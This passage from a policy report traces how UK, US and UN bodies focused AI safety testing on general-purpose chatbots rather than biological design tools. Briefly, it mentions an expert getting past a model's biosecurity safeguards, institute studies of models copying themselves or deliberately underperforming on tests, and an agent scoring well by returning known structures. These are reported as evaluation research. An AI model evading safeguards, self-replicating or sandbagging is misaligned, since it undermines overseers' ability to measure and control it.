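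The International AI Safety Report also says that safeguards for specialised tools "tend to lag behind" those for general-purpose systems. Developers can keep data about pathogens out of training, allow only selected researchers to use a model, or watermark its outputs. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts access to its protein-design model AlphaProteo. But researchers have not thoroughly tested many of these safeguards, and users can remove them from models with open weights. The report cites surveys showing that few of the tools have any safeguards. It leaves policymakers to decide whether to restrict open biological tools or support them for their benefits.

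The International AI Safety Report covers biological tools in more detail than the Seoul companies or ministers did, but a busy reader could easily miss this. In the executive summary, the paragraph on biological and chemical risks discusses general-purpose systems that supply information and laboratory instructions, and does not mention biological tools. The box on how developers assess these risks covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all its examples are language models or agents. That is partly because those companies had published assessments to describe, while biology laboratories that do not assess their models leave much less evidence to review.

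Like any scientific review, the International AI Safety Report depends on existing research, and Bengio and colleagues do not test models themselves. If governments and companies mostly test chatbots, even a writer who cares about protein-design tools will have more to report about chatbots. The Report's balance of coverage therefore partly results from the wider concentration on general-purpose models, and it may encourage governments to maintain that focus.

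The International AI Safety Report also describes a disagreement that affects how much specialised tools matter. Some experts think AI will mainly help people who already have relevant expertise work more efficiently, while others worry more about novices. A chatbot that explains basic laboratory work is most useful to a novice, whereas a protein-design tool is more useful to a trained biologist. People who worry mostly about novices therefore have a good reason to start with chatbots, but that reason is much weaker for those who worry about experts. The report does not resolve the disagreement.

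### Who decides what the Report covers

The UK government had limited the report's subject to frontier AI models before the scientists began work. Ministers then promised them independence, which Bengio said was important to him. Each edition states that the writers had full discretion over its content.

The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, also influenced the interim report. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and then commenting on the full draft. Some members were university researchers, and others were officials, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser. Neither Bengio nor the panel said whether any member had asked for the report to cover more narrow AI.

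The panel's role looks smaller in the second full edition. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel provided "technical feedback only" and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report. Bengio says that the decision to concentrate on emerging risks followed "extensive consultation", but does not say with whom. The published list of nominating countries no longer includes the United States but still includes China.

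A secretariat handles the report's administration. In 2026 it had nine staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The British Crown owns the copyright. Companies and civil society groups were among the outside reviewers of the drafts.

British officials influenced the report by choosing its subject, not by dictating the definition. The scientists reversed the officials' classification of DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold, and the government published the result. But the officials had asked for a report on frontier models, so the experts had to call some biological tools general-purpose to fit them in.

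Under this arrangement, the writers could include a dangerous specialised tool only if they showed that it was flexible enough or that a general-purpose agent could operate it. The Bletchley countries had written a clause that covered narrow AI because it could cause harm, but the Report's definition left that clause out.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations then set up its own scientific body, with a much wider remit. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish an annual report summarizing existing research on the "opportunities, risks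 and impacts of artificial intelligence", without prescribing policy, and may add thematic briefs.

The countries excluded only AI for military purposes from the panel's mandate, rather than limiting it to general-purpose or frontier AI. Read literally, the mandate covers protein-design models, hiring software and chess programs as well as chatbots.

That exclusion became firmer during the negotiations. In a United Nations draft from June 2025, the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the version that the UN General Assembly adopted, the panel's activities are "limited to" that domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its preliminary report, published in July, that it would not address autonomous weapons. It also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that such use concerns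 the military domain.

The UN panel's exclusion of military topics matters for specialised tools. The panel can still consider terrorist groups and lone attackers, but presumably not a government's secret weapons programme, which could employ trained biologists, the people best able to exploit a protein-design model. The International AI Safety Report had left military topics to other forums, but the UN panel does not cover them either. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but that treaty does not deal with biological design software.

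The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a wider mandate but still concentrated on general-purpose AI. It explained that foundation models and general-purpose systems were being deployed at scale and were therefore "the main topic of this report". It distinguished them from task-specific AI and wrote that "the distinction matters". Its mandate did not require this focus, and the panel did not cite a lack of time. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had given a similar reason for its own focus, that companies had deployed general-purpose AI widely.

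The preliminary report presents task-specific AI mainly as a source of benefits. The panel describes a system that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and praises AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and is now used by over three million researchers. Many governments that want practical uses for AI will find this part of the report more relevant than a discussion of weapons.

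The panel also argues that task-specific systems are "easier to govern in high-stakes domains than general-purpose AI". Its evidence comes from fields such as medicine, where a regulator can check a diagnostic tool against a defined purpose before doctors use it. This is a good argument for diagnostic software, but having a single purpose does not make misuse of biological tools easier to prevent. A protein-design model that anyone can download may have a well-defined task, but there may be no regulator to approve it and no way to withdraw it after release.

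The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is cautious about how much AI adds to the risk of biological weapons. It lists malicious use by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. According to the panel, studies show that AI is gradually reducing the expertise someone would need, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The passage refers only to "AI", so readers cannot tell whether the problem is a chatbot that gives advice, a tool that designs molecules, or the two together. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had already made that distinction, and the panel, which cites the report several times, could have used it.

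The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include Hoda Heidari, who helped write the 2024 and 2025 editions of the report; Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee on the earlier advisory panel; and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers. The United Nations naturally chose experienced people, and the other 35 members were free to disagree with them, but the overlap makes the panel's focus on general-purpose AI weaker evidence of an independent scientific judgement.

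The bodies have divided the work by type of risk, but not by type of AI. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's preliminary findings covered seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the environment, which include much of what Bengio and his colleagues had dropped five months earlier. The International AI Safety Report covers flexible biology models and refers to narrower ones. The UN panel could study all of them but has so far treated specialised AI mostly as beneficial. Before its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, the panel plans briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety, space, quantum technology and financial markets. Biology is not on the list, although the panel says it may add other subjects.

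## What the UK institute chose to test

The UK's AI Safety Institute could run its own tests, while Bengio's group could only review other people's. In its statement of approach of 9 February 2024, the institute defined advanced AI as highly capable general-purpose systems together with "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains". Under that definition, its staff could test a protein model without first arguing that it was general-purpose. They published no such test for another 32 months, and nobody announced a decision to exclude protein models in that time.

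### How the institute picked models

The AI Safety Institute wrote that it did not have the capacity to evaluate every released model. It had two dozen researchers, working in a field with virtually no established standards. It would therefore choose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities. It would base these estimates on inputs such as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and on how accessible the model was likely to be. The institute called these measures proxies and intended to develop more rigorous ones.

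Training compute works reasonably well for comparing large language models (LLMs), because developers train them in broadly similar ways and the ones that take more compute can usually do more, including more harmful things. It is a poor way to compare a chatbot with a biology model, which can be powerful in its own field after relatively little computation. ProteinMPNN, for example, is a popular tool that proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build and train their own versions of it in 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and the best of these matched the original on the main measure. Ranking models by compute would place ProteinMPNN below harmless chatbots.

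The accessibility criterion could favor either chatbots or biology models. Anyone who can type can use a chatbot, whereas running a protein model and interpreting its results takes some training. But biology models are easy to obtain, because developers usually release them with open weights. The institute did not explain whether "accessible" meant easy to use or easy to obtain. If it meant easy to obtain, an open protein model would score well on accessibility but badly on compute, and the institute's stated focus on "the most advanced AI systems" would probably have counted against testing the model.

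The plans for testing misuse also favoured LLMs. Staff wanted to know how far advanced AI lowers the barriers for people who mean to cause harm, which is largely a question about unskilled people. They limited the first agenda to areas where they or a partner had expertise. Their four techniques were putting sets of questions to a model, having experts probe it, testing it as an agent that plans and uses tools, and running human uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have existing tools such as internet search. Only the uplift studies would transfer easily to protein design.

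The institute did test one kind of AI that British officials had classed as narrow, image generators. Before the Bletchley summit, its researchers repeated an earlier academic study with newer models to check whether they reproduced social stereotypes. They found that the pictures had improved but the bias had persisted. So the institute's staff were willing to test something other than an LLM when the harm was bias.

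### The published record

The institute publishes only some of its results, because others are commercially sensitive or bear on national security. Its collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which examines scientific abilities of advanced AI that could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes, may have covered specialised tools that the public doesn't know about. Even so, the institute lists nearly a hundred blog posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. About a third describe results from testing AI models, and the table sorts these by what the researchers tested.

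| Year | Posts with test results | LLMs and agents built on them | Image generators | Biology models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to 26 October | 19 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

The 2024 row adds up to five because one post covers both LLMs and image generators. Some posts about methods or incidents are borderline, and a more generous count would raise the totals for LLMs but not for biology models.

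The institute's first detailed results, in May 2024, covered four LLMs from major companies. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using access the companies granted voluntarily. In 2026, the largest group of the institute's posts was about hacking, including separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

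In December 2025, AISI summarized two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. "We primarily evaluate general-purpose Large Language Models," the report said. It explained that LLMs had developed rapidly and that the frontier ones were the most likely to end up in high-stakes applications.

The wide use of LLMs is a good reason to check them for errors, bias and unpredictable behaviour, but a weaker one when the concern is deliberate misuse. Someone can use a protein model for harm even if no bank or hospital has adopted it. The International AI Safety Report also gave the other reason, rapid progress, which applied to biology models too.

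### What the chemistry and biology team measured

The institute neglected biology models even though biological weapons were among its first priorities. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI specified that its chemistry and biology evaluations covered LLMs. The team mostly measured how well a model could act as a knowledgeable adviser.

For one test, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and a similar number on chemistry, and gave them to both models and people with doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

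The team also asked models for protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions. Other LLMs graded the answers on a ten-point scale, and laboratory work confirmed that some of the protocols were feasible. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

In one of the two kinds of study that involved novices, people without a scientific background wrote a protocol for a virology procedure, using either a frontier model or only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the model group would have. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the advantage was clear but its size was uncertain.

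AISI also ran tests in the laboratory. It reported that novices could succeed at difficult tasks when they had access to an LLM, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This does not show that the LLM caused the success, because keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. The institute's summary includes no success rate for a comparison group.

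An outside trial makes the laboratory finding look less certain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, 77 with access to LLMs and 76 with access to the internet only. Four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence, too few to rule out either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from LLMs. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

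The results are compatible, because writing a good protocol is easier than carrying one out, and novices can succeed with an LLM even if it doesn't raise their success rate. Researchers put much effort into studying novices with chatbots, but none of these studies measured how much a trained biologist gains from a protein-design tool.

LLMs did use biological software in some of the institute's tests. In one, agents with web search and bioinformatics packages tried to design a circular piece of DNA of a kind that genetic engineers use every day. They could find the parts in online databases but struggled to assemble them in the correct order. The test measured the agents' skill with software that need not itself use AI. Tests like this cover the danger that British officials had described before Bletchley, of a chatbot operating a specialised tool.

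### Two studies of biological AI tools

On 26 October 2026, the institute published its first two blog posts about biological AI tools. Only one describes a direct test of biology models.

That study concerns the removal of data about pathogens before training, a safeguard that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had also discussed. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the filtering works. Seven of its twelve authors worked at the institute, and the others included researchers from the University of Oxford and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

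The team trained its own models on the design of ESM-2, one of Meta's protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It trained some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. It then compared them on standard scientific tasks, such as predicting a hidden part of a protein or the effect of a mutation. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. However, training on the missing data could remove the weakness for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering was moderately effective but not durable.

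This study tested biology models directly and gave governments a reason not to rely on filtering alone. It differed from the institute's evaluations of chatbots because the researchers built the models themselves instead of examining a released product, and they did not assess how much any tool would help someone cause harm. They noted that earlier work had concentrated on general-purpose LLMs and that specialised models "remain understudied".

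In the other study, *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan and colleagues asked LLM agents to rebuild three tools from each tool's published paper or only the abstract. The tools were ProteinMPNN; RFdiffusion3, a newer relative of RFdiffusion; and a closed-source program for designing molecules. All four agents roughly matched the closed-source program on the chosen measure, but none clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on RFdiffusion3 only by returning structures that scientists already knew. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

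The researchers were evaluating the LLM, and ran the released versions of ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 only to compare quality. Their finding still matters for specialised tools, because a developer who withholds code to prevent misuse may get less protection than expected. But the measures were narrow, and an agent that matches a tool on one score may not have reproduced everything the tool does.

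The institute seems to have done this work because of its concern with LLMs. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes the chemistry and biology team's job as dealing with risks "associated with frontier AI systems". That description covers agents that can build biological tools, but it less clearly covers a dangerous protein model that a university builds without help from an LLM, even though the institute's 2024 definition did.

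### The change of name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had changed the institute's remit along with its name in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

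In his letter, Kyle narrowed the range of harms the institute should consider but did not confine it to general-purpose AI. He told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which could include an open protein model from a university. By naming biological weapons first among the risks, he arguably strengthened the case for testing such a model.

The change did remove the institute's original reason for examining image generators, since its published tests of them had concerned bias. But it also looked beyond text because of crime. By early 2026 it had published an approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and formed a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. The institute was therefore willing to look at more specialised AI when a recognised crime or a government partner gave it reason to.

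### Where the extra resources went

The institute was short of staff in February 2024. Three months later, it had more than 30 technical staff, and by 2026 it had over 100. The government has also raised the institute's standing. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that it would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The institute used its new staff mainly to study LLMs in more depth. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, counted 16 models that the institute had evaluated by November 2024. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, put the total at more than 30 a year later. The number of models per year had hardly changed, but the range of questions grew. Staff examined whether LLMs could copy themselves, whether they could deliberately do badly on tests, and, in a study with more than 76,000 participants, how well they could change people's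 political opinions. In 2026 they added work on flattery and, with the government's Future of Work Unit, a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

Some of this is important work, but the institute also studied office productivity, so it could presumably have tested a protein model if it had thought one dangerous enough. It could also pay others to do research. It commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity tasks with or without frontier AI, and it worked with outside partners to organise a £27 million fund for 60 projects on aligning AI with human intentions.

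LLMs have come to take more work to test as they have improved. One of the institute's experts used a publicly known weakness to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. Companies also keep releasing models, and trying to keep up with all of them could occupy a team of 100 people, leaving no time for anything else.

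Capacity therefore explains the choices of 2024 much better than those of 2026. But it probably had a lasting effect, because the early choices shaped the institute. Its founders recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and built Inspect, a software framework for evaluating LLMs, with functions for conversation and for having one model grade another. Each new chatbot was then fairly easy to add, whereas a protein model required different measures and expertise. More money made the institute better at what it already did, and its published work did not include biology models until October 2026, in one study out of 19 that year.

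That study was already complete when the government announced its next funding increase on 24 October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the institute would receive an additional £120 million for testing and research. A separate National AI Biosecurity Initiative would receive £165 million, with £100 million for a new laboratory that would use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, and the rest for surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, agreed to be partners. The Treasury did not list testing biological AI tools among the initiative's purposes.

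## The United States: an early attempt to cover biological models

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit and almost exactly three years before the UK institute published its first study of biology models. The order required companies to tell the government about AI models trained with very large amounts of computation. It set a separate and far lower computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

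The rule lasted less than 15 months. American officials returned to specialised models several times afterwards, but they usually acknowledged the risk they posed and then did the detailed work on large language models.

### A threshold a thousand times lower

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". Each company had to describe its training plans, its protection against theft, and who held the model's weights. It also had to share results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave in dangerous or unwanted ways.

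The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, but they did not have to run such tests.

Biden left it to the Commerce Department to decide which models the duty covered. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were "primarily" biological sequences. The table applies the two thresholds to five hypothetical models.

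| Model | Training data | Operations | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Mostly text | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Larger chatbot | Mostly text | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| DNA model | Almost entirely DNA sequences | 5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Mixed model | Mostly scientific papers, some DNA sequences | 5 × 10²³ | No |
| Small protein model | Protein sequences | 10²¹ | No |

A developer could have to report a DNA model but not a chatbot trained with a hundred times as much computation. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced a protein model called ESM3 and said its training took just over 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. CIO Dive quoted a senior official who believed that the general threshold would not cover any system then on the market.

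*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that models trained on biological data would therefore have more oversight than general-purpose ones. That was right for two models of the same size, but the rule did not cover small biological tools at all, and compute is a poor guide to what such tools can do. RFdiffusion was trained on the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which are not obviously "sequence data", so the rule might not have covered even a much larger model of the same kind.

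The reporting duty also applied only to "companies", so the university whose lawyer puzzled over the Seoul footnote would probably not have had to report its protein-design model to the US government. Biden's separate requirement to report large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model fitted biological models poorly. It described a model trained on "broad data", with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in a wide range of contexts and is good at, or could easily become good at, tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, took this to mean general-purpose models such as GPT-4. ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, was large enough but hardly broad enough. The interim rule covered "any model" above the two computing thresholds, so the more natural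 reading is that companies had to report large biology models anyway. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that its model didn't meet the definition.

Biden also commissioned studies that did not depend on either threshold. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess which types of AI model might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and to recommend how to oversee them. The Defense Department was to pay the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study biosecurity risks, including those from generative models trained on biological data.

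The Commerce Department collected a first round of answers from major AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold for models as 10²⁶ operations and mentions no lower figure for biology. This suggests that officials had already dropped the biological threshold about four months before the order behind the rule was revoked, while the administration that wrote it was still in office.

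AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA now marks it as defunct. Trump withdrew the whole order, including the threshold for general-purpose models, so the revocation does not show that his officials thought biology models were less dangerous than chatbots.

### The request for information

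The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, made a second attempt under President Biden. On 4 October 2024 it published a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), and gave the public until 3 December to reply.

The institute wanted information on "chem-bio AI models", which it defined as any AI that helps people analyse or predict the make-up, shape or behaviour of chemicals and biological molecules, or design new ones. The definition did not depend on a model's breadth, size or compute. The institute's examples included foundation models trained on biological data, protein design tools, and tools for designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. The university's protein model would have qualified regardless of how many tasks it could do.

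The staff wrote that biological models could speed up drug discovery, but that someone might misuse them to design more harmful pathogens and toxins, or agents that evade existing biosecurity measures. A year earlier, British officials had mostly described the risk as depending on a chatbot operating the tool. The staff asked about that case too, but did not limit the risk to it.

Many of the questions concerned testing. The staff asked whether evaluators could adapt the benchmarks and red-teaming they used for other AI to models with specialised architectures, whether one method would work across different kinds of chem-bio model, and what made better evaluations hard to develop. They also asked about safeguards, such as controlling training data or filtering outputs, and about the effect of these models on DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers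 are asking for. Another question was how national AI safety institutes could make such models safer. A year after Bletchley, then, the American institute thought specialised tools might be part of its job but had not worked out what to do about them.

Public health specialists, biologists and policy groups replied to the request for information. The replies included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) and *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a public-private partnership for engineering biology. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) stressed that knowledge useful for making vaccines can also help someone make toxins. Steph Batalis's *Safety Considerations for Chemical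 and/or Biological AI Models*, for CSET, offered a toolkit explaining how pathogens and toxins cause harm and what policymakers can do about it.

The institute had promised only that the answers "may inform" its approach to biosecurity evaluations.

### Testing Claude with biology software

In the same month as the request, the American and British institutes were finishing their first joint test of a model before its release. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so the published biology results come from the American institute.

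The US staff used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. They chose five of its eight categories: DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, scientific figures, and tables. For sequences and cloning, they let the model write code using bioinformatics packages, which are programs for handling biological data. A sandboxed computer ran the code, and the model read the output before deciding what to do next.

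With these tools, Claude did slightly better than human experts on sequences. It was about level with them on tables, where it had no such tools, and clearly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The staff also ran the sequence and cloning questions without the tools, and found that the tools made a significant difference on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning.

The cloning result is weak evidence because it rests on only 33 questions, compared with 600 on sequences. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 33 questions and about two with 600, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tools. The comparison with people is also approximate, because the experts were allowed to skip questions and the models were not. The staff credited each skipped question with the chance of a correct random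 guess.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* said that the biology and safeguard results raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. The biology results alone hardly justify that alarm, because the institute's staff had measured help with ordinary research and noted that they had not examined knowledge of biological weapons.

The packages were all conventional software, not biological AI models. One handled sequences, another simulated cloning and a third designed primers, the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to start copying a longer piece. The test therefore showed what an LLM could do with such software, but not what RFdiffusion would add for an LLM or a biologist. Yet the staff had introduced the biology tests by listing novel protein design and genomic data analysis among the areas where AI was advancing fast.

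The two institutes argued that, because people who use AI often have specialised software, a test that includes such software gives a more accurate picture of the risks and benefits. The same argument would support testing an LLM with access to a protein-design model. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, which again covered the biological abilities of an LLM.

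### Guidance that left protein models out

About six weeks after the deadline for replies, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of its guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. NIST had added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. This draft was the institute's first obvious opportunity to use what it had learned about chem-bio models.

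In a note on scope, the staff wrote that "many smaller, domain-specific models can also be misused in harmful ways" but that the guidance did not address them. In the new appendix, they called specialised models, such as those for protein design, "important potential sources of risk". But because evaluating these models typically involved "other measurement approaches", the appendix would concentrate on how well a foundation model assists someone with chemical or biological tasks. In a footnote to the table of dangerous capabilities, the staff again put chem-bio models out of scope, but added that these models' ability to help design chemical or biological agents needed further consideration.

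Few of the documents behind this history give a reason for leaving out specialised tools. The institute's reason was that they are harder to measure, or at least need different measurements. Its staff also listed novel capabilities in biological design among the hardest to assess, because testers lack baselines to compare them with and safe ways to try them in a laboratory. This supports the explanation that such tools were left out because they were hard to assess, but the support is limited because the institute had not reported a failed attempt.

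A simpler explanation is that Biden's order told NIST to write guidelines for dual-use foundation models. The draft reproduces the order's definition of these models in full, including the phrase "broad data". The order gave biology models their own reporting threshold but left them out of the testing guidance. NIST staff could have gone further than the order required, but they had a legal mandate for foundation models and only a set of recent replies on biology models.

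The guidance did cover specialised tools, as things an LLM might use. The table lists "directly using specialized biological or chemical tools/models" as an ability to measure, and the staff suggested giving a foundation model access to biological AI models during safe tests. They cited the joint tests with the UK as evidence that tools matter. A company that followed this advice would examine a chatbot combined with a protein model more thoroughly than the institute itself had.

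The assumptions about who might cause harm favour different kinds of testing. One of the three suggested profiles of a non-state attacker has a doctorate or equivalent experience. But the staff recommended particular attention to how a model lowers barriers for "less sophisticated actors", which again favours testing chatbots.

Reviewers noticed that the draft had no category for biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) defined them in its comment on the draft, in terms close to those in the institute's request. The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then Trump had revoked the order that supplied the draft's definition, although the guidance also rested on a 2020 law and a national security memorandum.

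### From safety institute to standards center

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would be the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their commercial AI systems. It would also evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

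CAISI's remit includes specialised models, because Lutnick defined it by risks and did not require a model to be general-purpose. A company's protein-design software is a commercial AI system with possible biological risks, but a university's free model is less clearly commercial. CAISI was to work largely through voluntary agreements, which its predecessor had signed with leading AI companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all of them LLMs.

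The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating "frontier" AI systems for national security risks, including help with biological weapons, but left unclear whether a leading biology model would count as frontier. For biosecurity, the plan relied mainly on DNA synthesis screening. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check orders and customers.

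Screening has an advantage over testing models because a supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from RFdiffusion, a chatbot or a textbook. It therefore covers specialised tools without anyone having to classify them. But it fails if the software does not recognise a new design as dangerous, a possibility the institute had asked about in 2024. NIST still had a programme on the subject in August 2026, described in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

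On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies involved.

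A protein-design model has no cyber capabilities, so it falls outside the order however well it designs proteins. A chatbot that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking also appears to fall outside it, while a narrow model built only to find software vulnerabilities might qualify. The government was selecting models by the harm they could do, as the Bletchley countries had done for narrow AI, but it had chosen a different harm. The detailed framework, which officials finished in August, may cover more, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it.

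Specialists outside government remained interested. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026 by a Harvard group (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), has a separate section on governing biological AI tools, with recommendations. That section has three pages before the recommendations, compared with sixteen on the biological risks of general-purpose models, although an earlier chapter spends nine pages on evaluating risks from biological AI systems. Three years after Biden's order, there may have been less American policy on biological tools to describe.

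## Joint testing by the network of institutes

In November 2024, American officials launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, while they were still collecting replies to their questions about biological models. The network's members ran one joint testing exercise shortly before the launch and two more in 2025, and in 2026 they published guidance for other testers. Every system they tested was an LLM or an agent built on one.

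### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for a network dates from the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition" to build one. They said their institutes might share information about models, monitor harms and create evaluations together. The leaders praised the institutes for advancing the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems", a phrase that covers downloadable protein-design models as well as chatbots. On the same day, sixteen companies made commitments that applied only to general-purpose frontier AI.

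The network's membership changed before the launch. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would fill the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair.

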